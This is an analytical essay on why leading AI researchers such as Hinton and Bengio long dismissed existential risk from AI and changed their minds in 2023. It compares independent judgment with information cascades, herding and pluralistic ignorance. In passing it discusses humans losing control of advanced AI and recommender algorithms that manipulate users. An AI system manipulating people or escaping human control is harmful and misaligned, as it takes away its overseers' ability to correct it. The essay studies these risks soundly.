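This record is some evidence of independent judgment, but it is limited. Hinton and Bengio were defending their own research when they defied the field about how to build AI. Dismissing existential risk did not put that research in question either, so it did not test whether they would go against their colleagues when doing so hurt. They passed a better test in the spring of 2023, when they said things that cast doubt on their own life's work.

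Bengio was also isolated only briefly. From about 1987 he went to neural network conferences, where he met LeCun and eventually Hinton, and found people with "similar vision". A small group that turns out to be right when everyone else is wrong has good reason to trust its own members over outsiders, so someone who resists the crowd for years can still be easily persuaded by friends.

### Reasons that could turn out to be wrong

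The best evidence for independent judgment is that Hinton and Bengio had committed to specific technical claims and changed their minds when those claims came into doubt. The lecture *Deep Learning for AI* acknowledges that GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, wrote noticeably better text with 175 billion parameters, or adjustable connection strengths, than GPT-2 had with 1.5 billion. It says that making systems bigger would improve them a lot, but that deep learning had fundamental deficiencies "that cannot be overcome by scaling alone", including weak deliberate reasoning.

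GPT-4 was a direct test of the claim that Bengio and his co-authors had published in 2021, which he had based his forecast on. He thought GPT-4 reasoned better than ChatGPT, probably without any change in the basic design, and this made the claim look doubtful.

Hinton's case is odder, because he drew opposite conclusions from the same fact. In the 2020 interview with MIT Technology Review, he said GPT-3 was about a thousand times smaller than the brain, which has some 100 trillion connections. (By his own figures it was nearer 570 times.) He took this to mean that AI still had far to go, and said it would need a massive increase in scale and "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". In 2023, he took the small size of language models as a sign that they learned better than brains do.

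By the time Hinton lectured in Cambridge in May 2023, his brain-like methods had failed to keep up with backpropagation. The lecture's abstract, published in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), sets out his case for digital computers step by step without appealing to anyone's authority, so another scientist could judge each step on its merits.

LeCun put his name to the same list of deficiencies in 2021, but he still thinks AI needs a new design. People who judge for themselves often agree about what is missing and later disagree about whether somebody has found it.

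### How a new date can change everything

An outside observer might think that only social pressure could turn a calm researcher into an alarmed one within a few months. A simple calculation shows otherwise. Let the near-term risk be the chance that human-level AI arrives within 30 years, multiplied by the chance that people lose control of it if it does arrive:

near-term risk = P(arrival within 30 years) × P(loss of control, if it arrives)

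The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any of the researchers. Suppose someone thinks that human-level AI has a 5 percent chance of arriving within 30 years, and that if it arrives, there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. The risk of losing control in that period is then 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent. If, after seeing new machines, they raise the chance of arrival to 90 percent, the risk rises eighteenfold to 0.90 × 0.10, or 9 percent, even though their opinion about control has not changed.

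Hinton fits this pattern fairly closely, since he already doubted in 2015 that people could control something cleverer than themselves. Bengio fits it less well, because what he read about AI safety that spring also made him more doubtful about control, so his second figure probably rose too. If that figure had doubled to 20 percent in the example, the final risk would have been 18 percent, or 36 times the original. The new date would still account for a factor of 18, and the new opinion about control for a factor of two.

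Real forecasts can move almost as sharply. Irpan defines human-level AI as a system that can match people at 95 percent or more of economically valuable work. In 2015 he gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2045. In 2020 he gave it a 50 percent chance by 2045 and 90 percent by 2070, which implies about 58 percent by 2050 if the probability rises steadily between those dates. The chance he gave it of arriving within 30 years had therefore risen nearly sixfold in five years, although the date by which he gave it even odds had moved only from 2050 to 2045.

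Most of that rise did not require new evidence. In 2015 Irpan put the chance of arrival by 2050 at 50 percent, so by 2020 the passing of five years alone would have raised his 30-year figure from 10 to 50 percent. (He now considers the steepness of his 2015 forecast absurd.) Someone who is calm because a danger falls just outside the forecast period should expect to stop being calm fairly soon.

The calculation also leaves out everything that happens after 30 years. Suppose the researcher in the example is 95 percent sure that human-level AI will arrive one day. Then, provided that the arrival date doesn't affect the chance of keeping control, the risk over all time is 9.5 percent both before and after the change of mind, and the danger has only moved nearer. So the calculation explains how a person could honestly become alarmed, but it justifies their earlier calm only if they were right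 to leave out the distant future.

### Whether a distant danger can wait

Stuart Russell thought they were wrong to leave it out. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, published in October 2019, he asked readers to imagine that astronomers had found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. The right time to start depends on both when the danger arrives and how long a solution takes, and if nobody knows how long that is, the safe course is to start at once. If the solution needed 50 years of work, the problem was already urgent when Russell wrote. Bostrom had a similar fear, and told Khatchadourian that learning to control a superintelligent machine might take longer than learning to build one.

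The size of the possible loss strengthens the objection. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes its title as a slogan for the principle that the greater the potential damage, the less likely a risk has to be before people take it seriously. By that principle, the example's 0.5 percent chance that humanity loses control of its future is already high enough to take seriously. Few people would board an aeroplane with a one in 200 chance of crashing.

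In the longer version of his Mars remark, quoted in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, Ng said that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Russell thought the comparison with Mars was unfair, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI. He instead compared AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

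Ng still had a point, which the asteroid comparison obscures. Engineers can work out an asteroid's mass and orbit and calculate how hard they would have to push it, even 50 years ahead. In 2015 nobody knew what a human-level AI would consist of, and Bengio thought that this made it difficult to design safety mechanisms for one. Oren Etzioni had examined the problem before dismissing it. He told Khatchadourian that decades earlier he had explored the questions Bostrom was raising, in a brief paper, and had concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively.

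The reply is a stronger argument against detailed engineering than against thinking about the problem at all. Russell's main worry, that objectives would be badly specified, does not depend on how the machine is built. He could also point to existing systems, such as social media algorithms that had learned to get more clicks by manipulating what users wanted.

The future systems were also less unknown than they seemed. In 2014 Bengio's laboratory wrote its first paper on attention, a method that lets a network choose which parts of its input to focus on. In 2017 other researchers stacked many layers of attention to make the transformer, the design that language models use. So some of the methods behind the systems that alarmed Bengio in 2023 came from his own laboratory. He could not have known that in 2015, so it would be unfair to blame him for missing it. But if nobody knows what future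 AI will look like, it may look much like present AI, and few researchers seem to have given that possibility much weight.

Russell's objection is mainly about whether the dismissals were good judgments, and a bad judgment can still be independent. But it exposes a gap in the case for independence. The weakness of machines in 2015 explains why so many researchers thought human-level AI was far off. It does not explain why so many also concluded that its dangers could wait, since Russell had seen the same machines and drawn a different conclusion. Researchers needed a further reason for that second step, and several gave the same one, that nobody can make an unknown system safe. An engineer could well think of that reason unprompted, but could also have picked it up from colleagues.

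### Why they changed in 2023 and not in 2020

The dates are harder to reconcile with the claim that the dismissals were independent judgments. Much of the evidence about machines had been available for years, so if it changed these researchers' minds, they were slow to respond to it.

In December 2017 Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, described what happens when networks get more training data. The authors worked at Baidu, where Ng had been chief scientist. They tested machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition, and in all four the error fell according to a power law, which means roughly that

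error ∝ (number of training examples)^−b

where b is a positive number that depends on the task. If b were 0.1, for instance, every tenfold increase in data would cut the error by about a fifth, whether the network started with a million examples or a billion. Early in 2020 researchers published similar laws relating the performance of language models to their size, their data and their computing power. GPT-3 followed in May. It was 117 times the size of GPT-2, and it kept to the trend. Google published PaLM in 2022. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in the first months of 2023.

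Hinton noticed GPT-3. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay begun in 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern quotes Hinton's joke that GPT-3's performance, extrapolated into the future, suggested that the answer to life, the universe and everything was "just 4.398 trillion parameters". (That is 2 to the power of 42, and 42 is the answer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.) A model of that size would be only about 25 times as big as GPT-3. Hinton saw the trend clearly enough to joke about it, yet in October 2020 he was still asking for conceptual breakthroughs.

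The most convincing innocent explanation for the delay comes from Bengio. He told ACM ByteCast that he and others had seen the scaling curves in the years before ChatGPT. Researchers could tell from the curves how much better a bigger model would get at predicting the next word, but not that it would be able to hold a conversation. Bengio had thought that mastery of language was at least ten years away, perhaps several decades.

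Gwern, who thought researchers were badly underrating GPT-3, noticed the same thing in 2020. He wrote that its scores on the standard language tests would not lead a reader to expect the inventive text it could produce. In a 2022 follow-up, he recalled that the GPT-3 paper at first met with "much scoffing", but that opinion turned within half a year, after people had seen what the model could write. ChatGPT later let everyone see this at once. This excuse is weaker for Hinton, who told Lazarus that Google had had chatbots "quite a long time ago".

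Researchers also had reason to suspect that the trend would stop. Gwern, who took scaling more seriously than almost anyone, had expected returns to start diminishing before models reached GPT-3's size, and was surprised when they did not. If an enthusiast had those doubts before GPT-3, a cautious scientist could reasonably keep them afterwards and wait for another result.

Some people did respond in 2020. Irpan, for example, had believed that progress would slow because people would have to label ever more data by hand, an obstacle Bengio had also named in 2016. GPT-3 learned from ordinary, unlabelled web pages, and Irpan took this as a sign that the obstacle was becoming less serious. He also raised his estimate of how much future progress would come from computing power, from 50 to 65 percent. Even so, he moved his middle date only five years earlier. GPT-3 prompted him to write, but most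 of his reasons predated it. A researcher who made the same adjustment from a middle date of 2070 would have arrived at 2065, and would not have felt the need to warn anybody.

Hinton and Bengio also each responded to evidence that did not exist in 2020. Bengio was waiting for progress in deliberate reasoning, which he did not see until GPT-4. Hinton was still trying to make brain-like methods work, and did not think backpropagation might be the better method until they failed. This leaves a shorter gap, between PaLM's publication in 2022 and the beginning of 2023, when Hinton says he changed his mind. He may not have tried his joke on PaLM until late 2022.

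Gwern wrote, much less charitably, that AI researchers had no coherent theory of how progress happens and seemed to care mainly about calming the public and "remaining respectable". He concluded that their comments on AI risk were meaningless, because they would say the same things whether or not scaling led to human-level AI. He turned out to be wrong about Hinton and Bengio, who were saying something very different within three years. He could answer that their new view had become respectable by then. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because better machines appeared and the view became respectable in the same few months.

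The 2021 Turing lecture makes the innocent explanation slightly more likely. In it, Hinton and Bengio discussed GPT-3 in print without waiting to hear what others made of it, and they gave a reason for thinking that more scaling would not be enough. The models of 2023 then gave them grounds to doubt that reason. But the lecture is about what deep learning could do and does not discuss existential risk, so it is much stronger evidence that they formed their own timelines than that they had thought independently about the danger.

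### Being wrong and following others

The AI of 2026 has shown that the long timelines were mistaken. Models now finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can do much of the step-by-step reasoning that AI lacked according to the 2021 lecture. Machines may still need some years to match people at everything, but they are not "eons away" from it, and the expectation that reasoning would require a fundamentally new design was also wrong.

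The fact that so many clever people were wrong about AI risk doesn't show that they copied one another. If fifty people each read the same faulty thermometer, all fifty will report the wrong temperature without any copying. The reports will be the same if one person reads it and the other forty-nine repeat the number, so someone who later learns the true temperature still won't know how many people read the thermometer. A correct forecast wouldn't have proved independence either. If progress had stalled in 2020, researchers who had merely repeated Ng's opinion would have turned out to be right.

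Russell used to tell AI researchers a story about Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered how much energy atoms contain. In 1933 Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and came up with the idea of the nuclear chain reaction. According to Khatchadourian, who heard the story from Russell, Einstein was sceptical too, and compared splitting atoms to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds. Rutherford was badly wrong, but as the leading expert he can hardly have been deferring to others. Anyone who believed him without checking was deferring, and was just as wrong.

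In a more recent example, Fortune (2026) reported in early June that Hinton expected AI to surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade. He argued that a model can look for contradictions among its own beliefs and learn from them without new data, and added that Demis Hassabis "thinks the same thing" about this way of learning. If this way of learning disappoints, people will know that both men were wrong, but not whether they reached the idea independently or one persuaded the other.

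## The case that researchers followed one another or kept quiet

Some researchers may have concluded that the dangers of AI could wait because their colleagues thought so, while others may have doubted it and said nothing. The weakness of machines in 2015 does not explain why so many researchers held this view. Economists and social psychologists have studied both behaviors, and their theories imply that people who followed their colleagues would remember the period differently from people who kept quiet.

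### How a cascade starts

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) imagine people who decide one after another whether to adopt or reject something. Each person has one private piece of evidence and can see what earlier people decided, but not the evidence they had. Everyone wants to be right and doesn't care about fitting in.

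Suppose the question is whether a certain danger deserves work now, and the true answer is yes. At the start, yes and no seem equally likely, and each person's evidence points to the right answer 70 percent of the time. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol.

Ann has only her own evidence, so she follows it. Bob can tell from her answer what her evidence was. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he gives the same answer. If it doesn't, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.

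Carol sees both answers. If they differ, they cancel out, and she has only her own evidence to go on, as Ann did. But suppose both said no, while Carol's evidence favors yes. Her evidence cancels Ann's. Bob's answer is still some evidence for no, because he is more likely to have had evidence for no than to have said it because of a coin toss. If Carol calculates correctly, she will think no is about 57 percent likely and say no against her own evidence. Dan, who comes next, knows that Carol would have said no whatever her evidence was. He learns nothing from her answer, so he is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

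The chances after two people are as follows. The halves come from Bob's coin.

| Ann and Bob's answers | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes: a correct cascade begins | 0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 | 59.5% |
| Both no: a wrong cascade begins | 0.3 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 | 19.5% |
| One of each: no cascade yet | ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 | 21% |

If Ann and Bob disagree, the next two people start over with the same chances. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04 percent. In the long run, about a quarter of cascades are wrong (19.5 ÷ (59.5 + 19.5)).

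Each person would have been right 70 percent of the time alone, and watching everyone else raises that by only five percentage points. If a hundred people had shared their evidence instead, most of it would almost certainly have pointed to the right answer. In a cascade, the agreement of a thousand people is no stronger evidence than the agreement of the two who started it.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently worked out much the same idea and gave a more extreme example. A hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B, and A has a very slightly better reputation. Ninety-nine of them have private evidence that B is better, but the one person with evidence for A happens to choose first. The second person's evidence cancels the first person's, so she goes by reputation and picks A. The other 98 also pick A, although their combined evidence makes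 it practically certain that B is better.

A cascade can start sooner if the first person is known to be slightly better informed. If Ann's evidence is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's 70 percent, Bob will always follow her, and so will all the others. The whole group is then right 71 percent of the time instead of 75. According to the 2021 survey, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which limits this kind of influence. Reporters covering AI risk in 2015, by contrast, went to the most senior people first.

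### Which opinions could have spread this way

The model applies only when people can see one another's conclusions but not the evidence behind them. It poorly describes how researchers judged the abilities of machines, because they published their results and anyone could read them or run the programs. In the model, a wrong consensus eventually corrects itself if people can see the evidence.

Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades also tend not to form when people can answer in fine gradations, because each answer then usually reveals a little of the person's evidence. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are finely graded in this way. Whether its dangers deserve any attention now is closer to a yes-or-no question, and few researchers had published an analysis of it that others could check. A cascade is therefore a much more plausible explanation of why researchers thought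 the danger could wait than of why they thought AI was far off.

The AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI, which Selman and Horvitz chaired, shows how researchers could pick up a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. The panel's 2009 summary, which Yampolskiy (2021) quotes in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. David McAllester led the panel's work on long-term control, according to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, and he thought that machines able to design better versions of themselves would be "incredibly dangerous". The word "overall" allows for dissent like his, but a researcher who read only the summary would have learned that experts had looked into the matter and were not worried, without learning that one of the leading participants was.

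Whether it is sensible to trust such a panel depends on what its members are experts in. Yampolskiy points out that an expert on cement does not necessarily know where a building's emergency exits should go, and he thinks that people skilled at building AI do not necessarily understand its safety either. He would rather people listened to AI safety researchers. But many of those researchers chose the field because they were already worried, so their agreement has the same weakness as any other group's.

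### Why cascades break, and why this one didn't break sooner

Carol came close to trusting her own evidence. If somebody now publishes one new piece of evidence for yes, no better than what each person already has, her estimate that the answer is no falls from 57 to 36 percent, and she says yes. This happens even if a million people have said no in the meantime, because nobody after Bob added any evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity driven by punishment or a wish to fit in, which gets stronger as more people conform.

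A cascade therefore seems to fit the events of 2023 fairly well. ChatGPT was public evidence that everyone saw at once, and several well-known people changed their minds within months.

But AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and GPT-3 in 2020 were public evidence too. If researchers had been calm only because of a fragile cascade, either of these should have led many of them to reconsider. Aaronson did so after GPT-3, but Hinton and Bengio did not. They may not have seen these systems as evidence about the danger, or their opinion may have rested on something less fragile than a cascade, such as reasons of their own or the consequences of disagreeing.

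### Being wrong alone

Reputational herding means following others to protect one's own reputation. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argue that managers sometimes copy other managers' investments and ignore good information of their own, because they care how employers will rate their ability. Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in *Reputational Herding* that this argument assumes able people tend to agree because they each see part of the same truth, while less able people see only noise. Someone who disagrees with the others therefore looks less able.

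An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that half of all forecasters are able. The able ones all see the same sign, which is right 70 percent of the time, and the others might as well toss a coin. Two forecasters answer in turn. An employer who takes both answers as honest finds out later who was right, and should then give the second forecaster these chances of being able:

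| | First forecaster was right | First forecaster was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second forecaster was right | 64% | 47% |
| Second forecaster was wrong | 20% | 53% |

A forecaster who is wrong in company (53 percent) looks better than one who is right alone (47 percent), and one who is wrong alone looks far worse than either. The second forecaster is therefore safer repeating the first one's answer, whatever their own evidence shows. In a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) found that herding can occur in its model even if able people do not see the same sign.

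The employer in this example finds out who was right, but nobody in 2015 could check a forecast for 2070. The easiest way for colleagues to judge the forecaster was to ask whether he or she sounded like other sensible people. AI researchers also had a particular reason to be careful, because their field had been through "AI winters", periods when funding dried up after grand promises failed. Talk of superhuman machines sounded like another grand promise.

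Herding differs from a cascade in what people privately believe. In the cascade, Carol comes to believe that the answer is no, but a manager who herds for the sake of reputation may still believe the opposite of what he or she says.

### Doubts that everyone hides

In pluralistic ignorance, people also doubt privately, but they are wrong about what the others think. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) quotes an old summary of it: "no one believes, but everyone believes that everyone else believes". Daniel Katz found a case among American college students, which he and Floyd Allport published in 1931. Most white fraternity members told him they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted against it, thinking that most other members objected.

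A milder version occurs in lecture halls, where a confused student keeps quiet for fear of asking a stupid question, sees no other hands up, and concludes that everyone else understands. The student knows that fear explains their own silence but doesn't suspect the same of the others. *Pluralistic Ignorance and the Perpetuation of Social Norms by Unwitting Actors* traces many such cases to people who conform to be good members of a group and assume that the others are sincere.

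The most visible members of a group can make the error worse if their views are more extreme than average. In several studies of prisons, guards overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to inmates, partly because the guards with the harshest views tended to act as spokesmen.

Oren Etzioni similarly described what AI researchers thought, though he may have been accurate. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018) reproduces a press report of him arguing on stage with the writer Sam Harris. He told the audience that the people on Elon Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the idea of worrying now about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument". A young researcher with doubts about dismissing the risk would have gathered that hardly anyone in the field shared them. Etzioni could not know what his colleagues were keeping to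 themselves, and his own poll had asked them only when they expected superintelligence to arrive.

Stuart Russell had a different impression. In a passage quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he wrote that senior people who had never expressed concern in public were "privately thinking" that the field had to take the issue very seriously. This is the best direct evidence that some researchers hid their concern. But Russell gave no names or numbers, and people who agreed with him were the most likely to confide in him. Hidden concern would have to be common for this to be pluralistic ignorance, and only surveys of private opinion could establish that.

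### Yudkowsky's smoke-filled room

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this idea to AI in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students completed a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent of the time. Each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and the others looked calm too.

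Yudkowsky argues that a ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave the building anyway because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody will look foolish. (One reader replied that people leave because schools have drilled them to since childhood.) Yudkowsky thought that many AI researchers were waiting for such a signal without realising it, and that they mistook their fear of embarrassment for uncertainty about the technology. To tell the two apart, he suggested that researchers imagine everyone else accepting the same odds of human-level AI and approving of acting on them. If acting would then feel very different, they are hesitating because they fear embarrassment, not because they are unsure of the odds.

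Yudkowsky also described listening to a conference panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists tentatively answered. One suggested a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other suggested scoring high on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists' confidence about the distant future rested on "no models" and that they had been saying what was socially desirable.

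The panel's silence is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. A doctor can be sure that nobody will cure ageing in the next ten years and still struggle to name a treatment that nobody will find in the next two. Yudkowsky answers that anyone who can rule things out ten years ahead should find two years easier. That is fair if they claim to know which steps are coming, but the panel may have meant only that AI still lacked a great deal. Bengio did have a model of sorts, in which the missing part was deliberate reasoning. Yudkowsky's charge may apply better to researchers who had never had to explain their reasons.

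The essay also supports the opposing case. Its point about today's tools, which Irpan took up, describes a mistake that researchers can make without copying one another or fearing what others think.

Yudkowsky predicted that nothing would serve as a fire alarm until human-level AI was running. He was at least half wrong, because the extinction statement of May 2023 came close to an alarm in his sense by showing hundreds of experts at once that others shared their concern. But he also predicted that heads of important AI groups would still be scoffing at a very late stage, and LeCun and Ng still are. The statement's success fits his view of what had held people back better than it fits his forecast.

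### What it cost to raise the subject

Several researchers have described talking about AI risk as professionally risky. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that he had taken the prospect of superhuman AI very seriously since 2006. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes him describing this admission as "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles", to which he hoped he belonged.

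Even Russell, who had written the standard textbook, had little authority with deep learning researchers. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a machine learning researcher who had argued about the risk for 12 years recalls that colleagues dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" man. GOFAI is "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning. The label gave them a reason to ignore his warning without answering it.

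Students had more to lose. The same researcher remembers a period when professors told students who wanted to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, that it was a waste of time. *Diary of a Doomer* reports half a dozen such conversations per conference. But professors had said the same about deep learning in its early days, so they may have been no harder on AI safety than on any other unproven subject.

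According to Yampolskiy, some senior researchers also contacted the people behind a paper on deliberately malicious AI because they were worried about how it might affect the development and funding of AI research. He has also collected the words critics used about those who raised the risk, including "paranoid" and "crypto-religious". His list of objections to working on the problem includes "Keep it Quiet" and "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried". The second follows the reasoning of a cascade, because it uses other people's conclusion as the evidence.

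Russell gives the fullest description of how colleagues reacted. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Russell says that when a technical audience first hears of the risk, one can almost see the thought bubbles, all beginning "But, but, but...". Some people deny that the problem could be real. Others accept it but say that nobody can solve it, that other things matter more, or that it is best not to mention it. Still others propose an instant solution. Russell allows that some objections are substantial. His account is good evidence that people were defensive, but it does not show that they learned their objections from one another, since objections that come so quickly may also be ones that occur to any engineer.

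These reports describe mockery and discouragement, not lost jobs or rejected papers, and they come mostly from people who were worried about AI and felt ignored. Some prominent researchers spoke freely and did very well. Shane Legg said AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s and the risks would then become practically important. He and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google for about $500 million. Marcus Hutter and Murray Shanahan wrote about an intelligence explosion while they were professors at good universities. But *AI Researchers On AI Risk* includes these researchers because they were eminent, so it cannot include a student who dropped the subject on a professor's advice.

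Researchers probably did face a penalty for speaking out, and it was highest for those with the least standing. That penalty explains a doctoral student's silence much better than it explains the opinions of Hinton and Bengio, who had secure positions and, from 2019, their field's highest honour. The two men were not silent, either. Hinton called himself hopeless about AI in front of other researchers, which he would have been unlikely to do if he were protecting his reputation for soundness.

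### What each explanation predicts that people will remember

| If this is what happened | A convert should later recall | Closest testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | Assuming that others had good reasons | Aaronson, on his idea for a better chatbot |
| Reputational herding | A worry that he or she chose not to voice | Aaronson waited for GPT-3 before taking up the topic |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Surprise at how many colleagues agreed | Russell, on the private views of senior people |
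| Independent judgment | Particular reasons, and what overturned them | Hinton and Bengio, on how machines learn and reason |

Aaronson is the only convert who clearly admits to anything in the first two rows, and even he fits them imperfectly. His chatbot idea was about what machines could do, not their dangers. He also had a considered reason for staying away from AI safety, so his fear of critics may have delayed his announcement more than it shaped his opinion.

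Hinton's remark about self-censorship in companies and Bengio's about people who feared being judged both suggest herding, but neither man gives an example from his own life. Nor does either describe being surprised to learn that others had privately shared his doubts, as pluralistic ignorance would predict. Hofstadter is closer to a hidden doubter, but the engineers at Google were mystified when he confessed his fear. If they had secretly shared it, they would more likely have been relieved.

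The testimony of the best-known researchers who changed their minds best fits the explanation that they had judged the risk independently. The explanation that researchers followed one another or kept quiet is a better fit for people who have never given interviews, but there is the least evidence about them.

### "I deferred to my colleagues"

None of the leading researchers who came to take AI risk seriously has said that he once dismissed it because his colleagues did. This is the main objection to this account, and its defenders reasonably answer that people seldom notice when they are deferring to others. A graduate student might hear from everyone in the laboratory that AI is too far off to worry about, find the argument convincing, and repeat it for 20 years. By then the student can defend it well and thinks of it as his or her own opinion. Bengio may have had something like this in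 mind when he wrote that he had believed arguments still "commonly held in the AI community", though he does not say where he got them. Psychology experiments have also shown that other people can influence a person's opinion without the person noticing.

But if converts confirm the theory both by saying "I deferred" and by saying "I worked it out for myself", nothing they say can count against it. The theory also applies just as well to people who are worried. Bengio became more alarmed as he read the work of AI safety researchers, many of whom had read Yudkowsky. In the model, Carol reasons the same way whether the cascade she joins is right or wrong, so she cannot tell from her own reasoning which kind it is.

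If researchers picked up their opinions about the danger from one another, those opinions should cluster in particular laboratories, even among people with similar technical knowledge. There are hints of this among the researchers who were worried. Legg took his doctorate at the Dalle Molle Institute in Switzerland, where Hutter had also worked, and both wrote about superintelligence long before it was fashionable. But people with unusual interests also seek one another out, so a proper test would require knowing what students believed before they joined a laboratory.

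Borrowed wording is another clue, since two people who reach a conclusion separately are unlikely to choose the same image for it. Searching for shared images, such as the hills that Bengio took from LeCun, could show which arguments spread from person to person.

If ordinary researchers had been calm mainly because Hinton and Bengio were, many should have become worried soon after the two men did. Even if the true share was several times Bengio's joking estimate of 5 percent that autumn, most researchers had not followed them. They may have been judging for themselves or following LeCun.

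Such comparisons could eventually show how much of the field's opinion came from researchers following one another. They can't establish whether Hinton or Bengio individually did so, because nobody can find out what either would have thought in 2015 if he had spent his career among different colleagues.

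## Not having thought about it, and not wanting to

Some researchers who came to take AI risk seriously say they had not previously formed an opinion about it or adopted anyone else's. Hinton says he had mostly ignored the subject, Bengio says he had paid too little attention to it, and Carlini says he had not encountered a serious version of the argument before 2019. Bengio also admits that he preferred not to think about it.

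### When the question hardly comes up

A researcher who has never asked whether AI might be dangerous has weighed nothing, so his view isn't an independent judgment. It isn't the product of a cascade in the economists' sense either, because people in a cascade overrule evidence of their own, and he has none to overrule. If a reporter asks him, he will probably say that the danger isn't a serious worry, and anyone counting expert opinions will count his, although it isn't evidence about the danger.

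Colleagues can still discourage people from thinking about a question by making it seem not worth asking, without telling them what to think about it. A student who heard Ng's joke about Mars without the argument behind it would have learned mainly that sensible people did not discuss the subject.

This kind of inattention can be selective. As AI moved from universities into industry, Bengio began to think much more about its effects on society. He helped with the Montreal Declaration, led an international working group on responsible AI from 2020 to 2022, and worked with UNESCO on gaps in AI governance. He had years to consider what might go wrong and many people to discuss it with. He took up dangers that many others were already raising, such as discrimination and autonomous weapons, but gave little thought to loss of control, which few of his colleagues were discussing.

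This can reasonably be defended, since nobody can investigate every possible danger. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of psychological research, describes how people often stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough, because they expect finding a better one to take more effort than it is worth. A researcher who spent a month on superintelligence in 1995 would have lost a month of work on speech recognition, with little prospect of learning anything useful. Bengio thought it was good that some people studied AI safety and was "quite content" to carry on with his own research. Most scientists treat most questions outside their speciality the same way.

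But before setting a question aside, a person needs some reason to think it remote. If researchers took that reason from colleagues, their inattention doesn't explain where the colleagues got it. People who leave a question to specialists also have to listen to what the specialists find, and the field did this badly. Etzioni called worrying about superintelligence a fringe argument, and Hinton expected Yudkowsky to be crazy before hearing him out. The defence is also weaker for later years, because by 2018 DeepMind and OpenAI were openly trying to build human-level AI, and the question was no longer remote from the field's work.

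An opinion formed without much thought can be hard to improve later. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgments to others reasoned more carefully, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. Nobody asked most AI researchers to justify their view of existential risk until reporters started calling, and by then they had been forming impressions for years.

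Inattention is also an explanation that lessens blame. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reports that Hinton wished he had "thought about safety earlier" but had no "guilty regret", by which he meant regret for doing something one knew at the time to be wrong. A year later, *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (Sun, 2025) quotes him as saying, "I wasn't very aware of the risks, and so I don't feel guilty."

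His remarks to Bostrom in 2015 show that he was aware of some of the risks. In the interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he said that some "were always very obvious", so he was probably excusing himself only for having overlooked the danger that AI might take over. That may be fair, but a person who avoided a subject because it was unpleasant would also end up not very aware of it.

### How wishes affect reasoning

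Motivated reasoning is reasoning that a person's wishes push towards a particular conclusion. Kunda defines a motive as "any wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome of the reasoning. A wish to be right usually makes people think harder, while a wish for a particular answer affects which memories and rules of inference come to mind. People can't believe whatever they like, because they need a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They look for one and find it without noticing that they have searched only part of what they know. Bengio describes much the same thing when he writes that human nature leads people to find "comfort in reassuring arguments", and the arguments that comforted him were good enough to convince many other clever people.

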